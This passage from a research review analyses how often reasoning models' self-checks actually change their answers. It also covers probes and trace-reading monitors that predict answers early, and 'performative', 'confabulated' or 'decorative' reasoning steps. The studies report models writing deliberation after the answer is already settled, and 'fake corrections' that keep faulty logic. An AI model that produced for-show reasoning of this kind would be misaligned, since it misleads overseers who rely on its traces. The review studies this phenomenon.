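Over 90% of the passages confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models under 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Kang and colleagues report that this text made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, but the averages in their appendix give a range of 15% to 41%.

### The same corrections, counted by trace

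The appendix also gives the accuracy of the first and final answers. The gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong is the net share of errors corrected in the rest of the trace. All figures in the table are percentages, and the first three columns are averages over the five sets.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors removed | Errors removed, AIME | Errors removed, MATH500 |
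|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 | 0 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 | 2 | 29 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 | 5 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 | 9 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8 | 7 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 | 7 | 67 |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 | 6 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 | 3 | 67 |

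These figures are repairs minus breaks, so the true repair rates are at least this high. If DeepSeek-R1-0528 changed 1% of its right first answers to wrong ones, it must have repaired about 22% of its wrong first answers to reach its final score.

The 90% figure looks worse than these numbers because it counts passages rather than traces. Qwen3-8B's traces contain roughly 13,700 passages between candidate answers. Its gains on the five sets add up to about 113 traces, which is 0.8% of the passages but 15% of the roughly 735 traces that began with a wrong answer. (The table shows 19% because it weights each set equally.) Most passages were confirmatory because the model was usually right the first time and then repeated that answer several times. A good test would not have changed those answers either, so the figure doesn't mean that models miss 90% of their errors. Still, the number of wrong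 answers fell by only 7% to 19%, a small improvement for so much text.

About three quarters of the total gain in points, summed over the eight models, came from MATH500 and Olympiad Bench. On MATH500, 24 of DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers were wrong, but only 8 of its final answers were. Mistakes on easy problems may more often be slips, which rechecking can catch. But part of the gain may come from how answers are marked. Many MATH500 answers are expressions, unlike AIME answers, which are all whole numbers, so a first answer in an incomplete or unusual form could be marked wrong until the model rewrites it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected five of its first answers when checking them, all for formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

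Kang and colleagues found that six of eight models wrote more candidate answers per trace on MATH500 than on the much harder AIME 2024. Magistral-Small, for example, averaged 9.3 on MATH500 and 3.9 on AIME. They conclude that models do not match the amount of reflection to the difficulty of the problem. The counts support this conclusion, but MATH500 is also where the later text removed the largest share of errors.

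### How often a wrong answer survives

Kang and colleagues report that, in models they fine-tuned, a right candidate answer followed a wrong one 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. In the other cases, at least 94%, the next candidate either repeated the wrong answer or gave a different wrong one.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first full solution in a trace with the later ones, using five open-weight reasoning models. Its figures imply that the models replaced a wrong first solution with a right one in 5% to 8% of cases on AIME 2025, and in 1% to 4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each rate is the number of wrong-to-right cases divided by the number of cases that began wrong. The paper instead treats its printed percentages as probabilities, although they are shares of a total that excludes every case where both solutions were right.

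In these data, models replaced right solutions with wrong ones more often than the reverse. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 15.5% of the cases in that reduced total went from right to wrong, and 5.4% went from wrong to right. If the first solutions were as accurate as the first answers in Kang and colleagues' data (67.9%), these changes would lower accuracy by about 4 points, but Kang and colleagues measured a rise of 2.9 points for the same model and problems. A likely explanation is that Jiang and colleagues counted later solutions that never became the final answer, since a model can write a faulty alternative and still return to its first result.

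Wrong answers also go uncorrected on much simpler tasks. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) sorted 697 wrong traces from counting tasks by how they failed. In 57, the model wrote down a number before counting anything and then confirmed it. In another 140, it kept verifying until it ran out of tokens. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often similar checks succeeded.

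### Training on traces with more checking

Models improve when they learn from traces full of reflection, even though reflection changes so few answers. Kang and colleagues investigated why by fine-tuning two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on traces from reasoning models. They chose traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of the training data, cutting the traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest traces covered 6,754 questions and the one with the longest only 3,405.

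With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six candidate answers per trace scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. The text after the first answer contributed only 0.3, although it was 5,636 tokens longer on average. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was 3.8 points, and the text after the first answer contributed 1.15 of them.

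All the extra training text came after a first answer, yet it mainly improved the trained models' first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the later passages show other ways to solve the same problem, which helps the model on new problems. That would fit the results, but they did not test it separately. They could have tested it, for example, by training on several independent solutions to each question.

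They also trained the models on examples of correction, but this did not make these small models better at it. For about 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which a right candidate answer followed a wrong one and another in which every candidate was right. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training mixture from none to all. Llama's chance of following a wrong candidate with a right one was 5.0% with no corrective traces and 5.3% with only corrective traces. For Qwen, it was 4.1% and 3.6%. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points across the mixtures, with no clear trend.

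Reinforcement learning also improved mainly the first answers. Kang and colleagues compared MiroMind models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with the same models before reinforcement learning. First answers accounted for 7.7 points of the smaller model's improvement and 4.6 points of the larger one's, while reflection added another 0.1 and 0.3 points. These small additions slightly understate the change in self-correction, because a model with fewer wrong first answers must correct a larger share of them to gain the same number of points.

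### Stopping at the first answer

Kang and colleagues used their findings to shorten Qwen3-8B's traces. A small classifier detected sentences containing a candidate answer. A second classifier predicted from the question alone whether the trace was likely to include a correction. The software ended the trace at the first candidate answer, or at the third if the second classifier predicted a correction. The table gives averages over the five sets.

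| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 84.7% | 15,125 |
| Always stop at the first candidate | 80.9% | 10,601 |
| Stop at the first or third | 81.8% | 11,414 |

The combined method used 24.5% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, which means about 19% more wrong answers. On MATH500, always stopping at the first candidate more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 2.6% to 5.6%, and the question classifier reduced it only to 4.0%. Stopping early removes the occasional correction that follows a confirmatory passage, even if the passage itself may be unnecessary.

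The rule stops the reasoning without estimating whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues used a probe that does estimate this. It saved about as many tokens on MATH problems and lowered the score by only 0.4 points, though with a different model.

### Rechecks of intermediate results

Counting candidate answers leaves out the checks a model makes before its first answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* covers these earlier checks in four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers split traces on AIME, AMC and MATH500 problems into steps at line breaks and had GPT-5 mark every step that evaluates or revises the model's own reasoning. These reflective steps often made up at least a third of the trace. For every model, their share was highest on MATH500, the easiest set.

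GPT-5 then divided the reflective steps into "rethinks", which change the strategy, and "rechecks", which verify a result already in the trace. For Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of reflective steps were rechecks, and the share was higher on the easier sets. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory.

Checking can become repetitive. In one trace in the paper, the model counts the numbers up to 2003 that are not divisible by 3, 23, 29 or 2003, and correctly gets 1,233. It goes back over the calculation and writes "Correct" after each part. Then it writes "Wait, but let me check if that answer makes sense" and starts again.

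A human expert independently labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert found 518 rethinks, 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones, so about 11% of rechecks corrected something. A long trace can still contain several corrections. If a third of the lines in a 300-line trace are reflective, and 5.4% of those are corrective as in this sample, the trace would contain about five successful corrections.

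GPT-5's instructions count a check as confirmatory both when it passes a correct result and when it misses a real error. The 85% to 95% therefore combines checks that had nothing to find with checks that failed, and the paper goes too far in calling them all redundant. Elsewhere, the same paper reports that about 30% of 10,000 rechecks, collected from a different set of problems, were "necessary" because they found or corrected an error. The different problems and labelling instructions may explain some of the gap, but the results at least show that the corrective share is not a fixed property of these models.

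The researchers used this collection to suppress checks that looked unnecessary. When a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, software retrieved the 30 most similar past cases. If the recheck had been unnecessary in more than 80% of them, the software inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking and that the model should proceed. For comparison, the researchers also suppressed every recheck that the classifier detected. The table pools 2,294 traces per model from five sets, with Olympiad Bench added.

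| Model | Accuracy, no suppression | Accuracy, all suppressed | Accuracy, selective | Tokens saved, all suppressed | Tokens saved, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% | 12.7% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% | 11.0% | 7.75% |

Suppressing every detected recheck lowered all three models' accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Some of the rechecks were evidently useful, although the inserted sentence may also have lowered accuracy by affirming wrong results. Selective suppression avoided most or all of the loss. Its apparent gains for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B were 11 and 13 extra right answers out of 2,294, too few to show that less checking improves accuracy.

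The paper claims savings of up to 20.3% for the selective method, but that figure came from full suppression on MATH500, where the selective method saved 16.8%. The wording of the inserted sentence also mattered. After a bare "No need to check", the model sometimes wrote that it would check anyway, and this could repeat in a loop.

### Corrections made before the first answer

The strongest evidence that self-correction inside a trace contributes something comes from before the first answer. Lee and colleagues found about three checks of intermediate steps for every check of a whole answer, and they also traced which steps led to the final answer. Of the steps that a model later corrected explicitly, 5% contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 20% of the corrected versions. A judge model rated 84% of the corrected versions as right, so most of the right corrections did not contribute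 to a correct final answer.

On mathematics and science problems, 78.1% of the reasoning steps that a model commented on positively in its own work were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of those it commented on negatively. A negative comment is therefore a warning sign, but not a reliable one. The comments could reflect how difficult a step was as well as any check the model made of it.

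Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B corrected errors less effectively later in its trace. They inserted prompts telling the model that it had made an error. The errors were in the first fifth of the trace. When prompted during its first solution, the model truly corrected 67.1% of them. When prompted during later solutions, it truly corrected only about 5%. Another 64.2% of its responses were "fake corrections", in which it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and 31.1% made no correction. The prompts were outside feedback, an advantage the model would not normally have. The experiment does not show whether the decline came from having finished a solution or from distance, because the early errors were further back by then.

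*RetroThinker* (2026) trains a speech model to revisit its reasoning while the user is still asking the question, so the model should have more to correct than one that starts with the full question. A language model classified 23% of the revisions as corrections of earlier logical errors, 32% as additions of new information from the user, and 42% as leaving the step logically the same. The 23% isn't comparable with the rates for ordinary traces on mathematics problems, because the training encouraged revision and new information kept arriving.

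### Code, agents and newer models

Comparable counts for programming seem to be missing. The nearest evidence is in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut short stored reasoning traces for 866 Python tasks and had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning switched off, write each solution from what remained. Keeping only the first half of a trace caused no statistically significant loss in performance. Cutting soon after the first complete solution code improved results with some models' traces and worsened them with others'. Because the researchers corrected for 180 comparisons, they could easily have missed small losses. Qwen3-32B may also have repaired faults in the draft when it wrote the solution afresh.

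*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) compared 2,452 traces that led to valid results on coding tasks with 924 that did not. The failed traces were longer but had a smaller share of verification steps. On AIME problems, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found backtracking, by one of its stricter definitions, in 98% to 99% of wrong traces and 77% to 84% of right ones. Verification and backtracking are different behaviors, and difficulty affects both, so neither comparison shows whether a check repaired anything. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini revise its finished reasoning on 26 failed programming tasks. The model solved one task when given hints about the type of fault and one when given no hints.

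*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label hypotheses, tests and changes of belief in the traces of AI agents doing scientific work. In 71% of the traces the agent never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised one after contrary evidence. An agent whose first hypothesis was right had no reason to revise it, so 71% is not a failure rate. The agents also received results from their tools, so they did not make these revisions entirely without outside feedback.

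Most work on more recent models does not measure how often a check changes the answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) covers GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3 on a visual task and counts words such as "wait" and "actually". *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) divides the traces of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 by type of effort and leaves out closed models.

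Counts of changed answers come almost entirely from open-weight models on competition mathematics, with some from multiple-choice science. There seem to be no such counts for factual questions, long-form writing, programming or agent tasks. Long-form writing is hard to measure this way because there is no single right answer to compare a draft with. Programming should be easier, since researchers could run every complete draft in a trace against the tests and record whether later drafts pass more of them.

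## Whether the answer is settled before the checking starts

Counts of changed answers do not show when a model reached the answer it kept. If the model had in effect settled on 408 before it wrote "let me double-check", the text that follows is performative reasoning, which reads as deliberation although the answer is already fixed. Four studies have tried to find the point at which a model settles on its answer, or to measure how much each step contributes to that answer. All four found plenty of text that seemed to make no difference to the answer, but some of their results depend heavily on how they defined and selected that text.

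### Predicting the answer from an unfinished trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer before its reasoning trace ends. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond usually take several steps of reasoning.

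One method is a probe that reads the model's activations up to a given point and predicts which option the model will choose, whereas the probes described earlier predicted whether an answer was right. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, this probe was correct 88.0% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. An identical probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, close to chance, so the information must have come from R1's activations. Another method, forced answering, cuts the trace off and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. The third uses another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor, which is given only the text so far and predicts the answer it will reach.

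On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To put a number on the difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace and compared the slopes:

performativity = |average slope of the probe's accuracy − average slope of the monitor's accuracy|

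Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 over a trace, while the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.90. If the length of the trace counts as 1, the average slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, and the performativity is 0.40. The same calculation works with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
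| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's results differ sharply between the easy and hard questions. The difference is much smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose figures on the hard questions are more than half of those on the easy ones.

Because the measure compares slopes, it cannot detect a constant lead. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, performativity would be zero. R1's performativity of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore doesn't mean that its answers were completely undecided at the start. At that point, the probe, forced answering, or both already gave the right prediction for about 60% of the questions. With two independent guesses, at least one would be right for 44%.

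The monitor's instructions also widen the gap. They were not to solve the question, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to return "N/A" when in doubt. This stops the monitor from relying on its own knowledge, but it also delays its predictions. On an easy question, an ordinary reader could often guess the model's answer without seeing any of the trace.

Even so, some traces look like a performance. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before R1 had written any reasoning, the probe gave option B a probability of over 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same.

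### Backtracking in confident and less confident traces

Boppana and colleagues found that models backtracked less often when their answers were already fixed, which suggests that backtracking is not just a habit of style. They called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. Of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, 215 met this standard. Gemini then marked inflection points, where R1 corrected itself, reported a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. R1's highly confident traces had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, and its other traces had 4.5. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

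This is good evidence that backtracking often accompanies real uncertainty, but it doesn't quite support the abstract's claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's estimate. Given R1's overall rate of 3.8 inflection points per 100 steps, the highly confident traces must contain about 15% of them. Some of the other traces may also have had no large shift, since a trace whose estimate stayed at 70% throughout would be in that group. Difficulty could explain part of the difference, because a hard question makes a model both less certain and more likely to reconsider.

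The count also leaves out the most common kind of check, the kind that confirms an answer. Gemini was told to mark only genuine changes of course, so "let me double-check, yes, 408" would not qualify. The result is a reason to take "wait, that's wrong" seriously, but it has little bearing on confirmatory checks.

If an inflection point reflects a change in the model's answer, the two should occur close together. Boppana and colleagues looked at windows of ten steps and counted any change of 20% in the probe's leading estimate as a shift. In R1's traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in windows without one on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. With gpt-oss-120b, inflection points seemed to come before the shifts. Other window sizes and thresholds gave substantially different patterns, so they concluded that there is no consistent relationship at this scale.

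Sometimes the probe's estimates clearly match the text. On a question about Python 3, the probe's estimate for option B reached 90%, but that option followed the rules of Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's estimate shifted to another answer. So a 90% estimate does not prove that an answer is settled. The "highly confident" label excludes cases like this only because the researchers apply it after seeing the whole trace.

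The probe can also end a trace as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. With R1 on MMLU-Redux, a threshold of 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% and saved 50%. The abstract reports different savings, up to 80% and 30%, at similar accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, keeping 97% of that accuracy lowers it to 87.3%, which means 27% more wrong answers.

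### The sentence where the answer becomes stable

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to look for a single turning point. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the start of that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

boundary = the sentence i with the largest value of (confidence after i − confidence after i − 1)

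If confidence starts at 0.10 and then goes to 0.15, 0.20, 0.92 and 0.95, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises most. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly.

The study also covered Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "check" were about equally common before and after the boundary, so a reader can't use these words to tell whether the answer is still open.

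Some real self-correction took place before the boundary. In many traces, the model would have given a different answer with fair confidence if stopped partway, but it later dropped that answer. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the average probability of these interim answers was 0.69. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same interim answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random slips would vary more, so the interim answers probably came from recurring misconceptions or partial results that the model had not yet combined.

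The way the researchers selected the traces makes it harder to draw conclusions about checks after the boundary. They kept a trace only if the model answered wrongly without reasoning and the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Nearly all the traces they kept must therefore have ended with the right answer. A good check would not have changed those answers, so the data cannot show whether similar checks would correct a wrong answer the model had already committed to.

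In another test on AIME 2025, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 and measured how often the final answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes after the boundary | Changes up to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, although the comparison is slightly unfair. The traces with early changes ended at the boundary, so they lacked later text that might have helped the model recover. The last row also contradicts the paper's claim that the later steps have "little to no influence" on the answer, since changing half of the numbers in those steps altered 28% of the answers. Errors in the later text can therefore overturn the answer, even though later text that agrees with the answer leaves it in place.

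The researchers also trained a probe to detect the boundary while the model is writing, and used the probe to end the trace. The abstract reports that this shortened traces by up to 55% "with negligible impact on model performance", while the conclusion gives a maximum of 35%. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of the tokens.

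### Text that continues after the answer

Li and colleagues compared when a model reached an answer internally with when it wrote that answer down. They tested nine open-weight models of about 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. For each step, they recorded whether the right answer had passed their 30% threshold internally and whether it had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

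In the other 38.1%, the model had not necessarily settled on its answer before writing it, because a mismatch also occurs when the right answer appears in the text first. In a multiple-choice question, this may happen simply because the model is listing the options. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, the written answer did tend to come before the internal one. Agreement can also be misleading, since a trace that never reaches the right answer, internally or in writing, counts as agreeing at every step.

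The paper's second main finding is that 58.0% of 168,302 mismatches were "confabulated steps", which it describes as text written after the model had committed to an answer. A step qualifies if it has a mismatch and the probability of the right answer changes by less than 0.02. That probability doesn't have to be high. If it stayed at 0.01 while the text already contained the right option, the step would count as confabulated even though the model had not committed to that answer. In Gemma 3 27B, a design feature compresses the output probabilities, and all 5,880 of its mismatches were classified as confabulated. Leaving that model out lowers the share only to 56.5%, but the other models' steps were classified by the same rule.

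The rule also largely explains why the committed answer never changed during such steps. Li and colleagues examined 1,704 of these steps, less than 2% of the total, and the right answer's probability averaged 0.85 across them. A step that lowers that probability from 0.85 to 0.83 cannot put another answer ahead.

The test that replaced such steps with unrelated text is better evidence. Across 1,733 traces, replacing one such step lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a nearby step and 2.1 for a random one. The difference is statistically significant, but replacing any single step had little effect on accuracy.

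The average also combines very different results across tasks. The replacement raised accuracy by 9.7 points on a task about tracking swapped objects but lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems whose steps depend closely on one another. On PrOntoQA, at least some of the supposedly empty steps contributed to the answer.

### Scoring each step's effect on the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each sentence directly. Their True-Thinking Score is based on P, the probability that a model made to answer immediately after the sentence gives the same answer as it does after its full trace. The researchers altered each sentence by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3, or deleted it if it had none. They measured P with the original and the altered sentence, first after the original earlier text and then after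 earlier text with altered numbers.

necessity = P(original sentence) − P(altered sentence), after the original text

sufficiency = P(original sentence) − P(altered sentence), after the altered text

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose a trace has correctly worked out that 17 × 24 = 408 and then checks the result with 17 × 25 − 17 = 408. The probabilities of 408 might be:

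| Earlier text | Original check | Altered check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31. Necessity alone (0.02) would make this check look useless, because the earlier text already leads to 408. Sufficiency (0.60) shows that the check can bring the model back to 408 when the earlier text is wrong. If the model ignored the check, both probabilities in the second row would be about 0.10 and the score would be 0.01. Of the measures in these four studies, sufficiency comes closest to testing whether a check would help if the model had made a mistake, although the mistakes it uses are artificial.

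When Zhao and colleagues tested 2026 models on MATH problems, about 35% of the steps in the traces of Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those in Qwen3.6-35B's. At a score of 0.005, the two differences add up to 0.01, so altering the step changed the probability of the answer by at most one percentage point. They call such steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks.

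In the paper's main example, the model ignores a correct check. The researchers altered numbers in the text before the check, left the check intact, and asked for the answer. The model gave a wrong one. In a parallel example, the model followed a check that would look equally sound to a reader and recovered the right answer.

Another low-scoring check comes from a question about the side of an octagon cut from a 10-inch square. The model calculated 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.142 and gave 4.14. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute", repeated the subtraction with more decimal places, and got 4.14 again. Each step of the check scored below 0.005. The check would have been of little use anyway, because it repeated the last line of arithmetic and could not have found a mistake in the geometry.

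### Does a low score mean that a step is decorative?

A step can score low for reasons other than being for show. If the model can answer from the question alone, P is close to 1 in all four conditions and every step scores close to zero. A strong model could probably solve many MATH problems this way. At the start of a hard problem, P may be close to zero in all four conditions, so even a step that the rest of the solution needs can score low. The score also misses delayed effects, because the model has to answer straight after the step. If a check sends the model back to a faulty line and the model corrects it several sentences later, the check's score does not reflect that correction.

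The alterations cause problems too. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked it. Altering the check hardly affected the model's confidence in cot x, so the check scored almost exactly zero. But the altered version contained obvious nonsense, such as a stray 4 and changed exponents, which the model was right to disregard. The model could also still copy the answer from the earlier text, because the researchers altered only numbers there and "cot x" contains none. The near-zero score is therefore very weak evidence of whether the model used the original check.

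Another difficulty is that a check of correct work is redundant by design, so its necessity should be close to zero and only sufficiency can distinguish a good check from an empty one. The artificial errors may not test sufficiency fairly, because small changes scattered through the earlier text can look unlike a real misconception. A check that restores the right answer after such changes might still fail when the model has misunderstood the problem.

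The paper's best answer to these objections is a pruning experiment. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, the model's accuracy on MATH stayed about the same, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. If the low-scoring steps had only duplicated one another, removing them together should have lowered accuracy more. But the remaining steps may have included the answer, which the model could repeat.

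They also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano on traces pruned this way. On MATH, its traces shrank from 732 to 488 tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper reports a 66% reduction, but 488 is 67% of 732, so the reduction is 33%.

A steering experiment tested whether models could use the steps they had ignored. The researchers subtracted the average activations for steps with a score of zero from the average for steps with very high scores, then added the difference to the activations of a chosen step. In three small models, this caused wrong answers in 14% to 60% of cases where the model had correctly disregarded an altered step. A random change of the same size did so in 2% to 22%. Steering in the opposite direction made the models disregard altered steps that had misled them, and restored the right answer in 35% to 91% of cases. Random changes also restored it in 21% to 77%.

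When researchers steered models towards correct checks that the models had ignored, at best about 51% of the wrong answers became right. This suggests that the checks contained usable information that the models had failed to act on. But the experiment included only wrong answers, so it could not show whether steering would also make right answers wrong, and some of the corrections may have come from disturbing the models rather than from the checks.

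### Easy and hard questions

All four methods indicate that models often continue writing after they could have given the same final answer, and that this later text can look just like the reasoning that produced the answer. The methods give much less consistent results on how long models continue. Boppana and colleagues consider this to depend mainly on the difficulty of the question, whereas Scalena and colleagues report that the model family matters more.

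Both could be right, because Scalena and colleagues removed the questions that models answered correctly without reasoning, which are the ones where Boppana and colleagues would expect the most performative text. On the remaining questions, Gemma still settled on an answer early and gpt-oss-20b late. So the answer is often settled from the start when a question is easy for a model, but when the question requires reasoning, how much the model writes after settling on an answer seems to depend on the model.

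The results from Li and colleagues also vary with the task. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step, rather than at a nearby one, raised accuracy by 4.5 to 10.3 points on four benchmarks with simple answers. It made no measurable difference on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond, which involve more calculation. They also found that internal and written answers agreed least where reasoning raised accuracy most, but this result depends on one planning benchmark, ProsQA. The correlation is −0.42 with ProsQA and +0.09 without it, so it is weak evidence against relying on traces for hard tasks.

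A model's size also affects how difficult a question is for it, but the studies suggest different effects of size. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, Boppana and colleagues could generally predict larger models' answers earlier, presumably because those models already knew more of them. On MATH, Zhao and colleagues found fewer low-scoring steps in larger models. The studies' tasks and measures differ too much to resolve the disagreement.

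For self-correction, the most important case is a model that settles early on a wrong answer and then checks it. Scalena and colleagues excluded nearly all such traces, and the signal that Li and colleagues used tracks only the right answer. Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final answers, right or wrong, so their traces must include some early commitments to wrong answers. They did not report separately how often later reasoning overturned these commitments, but their Python example shows that it can. With their probe and an answer key, they could calculate a repair rate for traces in which the model was confidently wrong at the start.

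## What happens when the checking is cut out

If the text a model writes after settling on its answer makes no difference, removing it should not make the model less accurate. Researchers have tried removing it in two ways, mostly to save tokens. Early exit ends the trace once some measure of the model's confidence passes a threshold. Suppression lets the trace run but keeps the model from writing words that often introduce a check, such as "wait".

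Early exit and suppression remove different text. *Oops, Wait* (2026) located the point in a trace where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, "wait" typically extends or reconsiders the reasoning ("Wait, but in this case"), and after it, "wait" generally introduces a double-check or a restatement. Exiting after the jump therefore removes mostly double-checks, while suppression also interferes with the reconsideration that leads to the answer.

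### Ending the trace when the model is confident

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, treat each "wait" as an opportunity to stop. When the model writes the word, their method, DEER, replaces it with a prompt for the final answer, and the model gives a trial answer. The software then calculates

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens of the trial answer. If the confidence is above 0.95, the trace ends and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning.

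The table gives the percentage of right answers with the full trace and with DEER for three of the 11 open-weight models tested.

| Questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.6 → 90.6 | 95.1 → 95.3 | 96.7 → 96.3 |
| MATH-500 | 87.4 → 89.8 | 93.8 → 94.0 | 93.8 → 94.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 78.8 → 85.0 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 92.5 → 95.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 41.7 → 49.2 | 70.0 → 76.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 |
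| GPQA-Diamond | 23.7 → 31.3 | 60.1 → 57.6 | 63.1 → 64.1 |
| Average tokens saved | 38.5% | 42.9% | 19.1% |

Average accuracy rose for all three models. The clearest loss was on GPQA-Diamond, where DEER removed 60% of Qwen3-14B's text and the model got five fewer of the 198 questions right. The length reductions for QwQ-32B are doubtful, because two of its full-trace lengths are identical to those of other models in the same table, which looks like a copying error. On three sets of programming tasks, DEER cut 64% to 80% of the tokens for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and their average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

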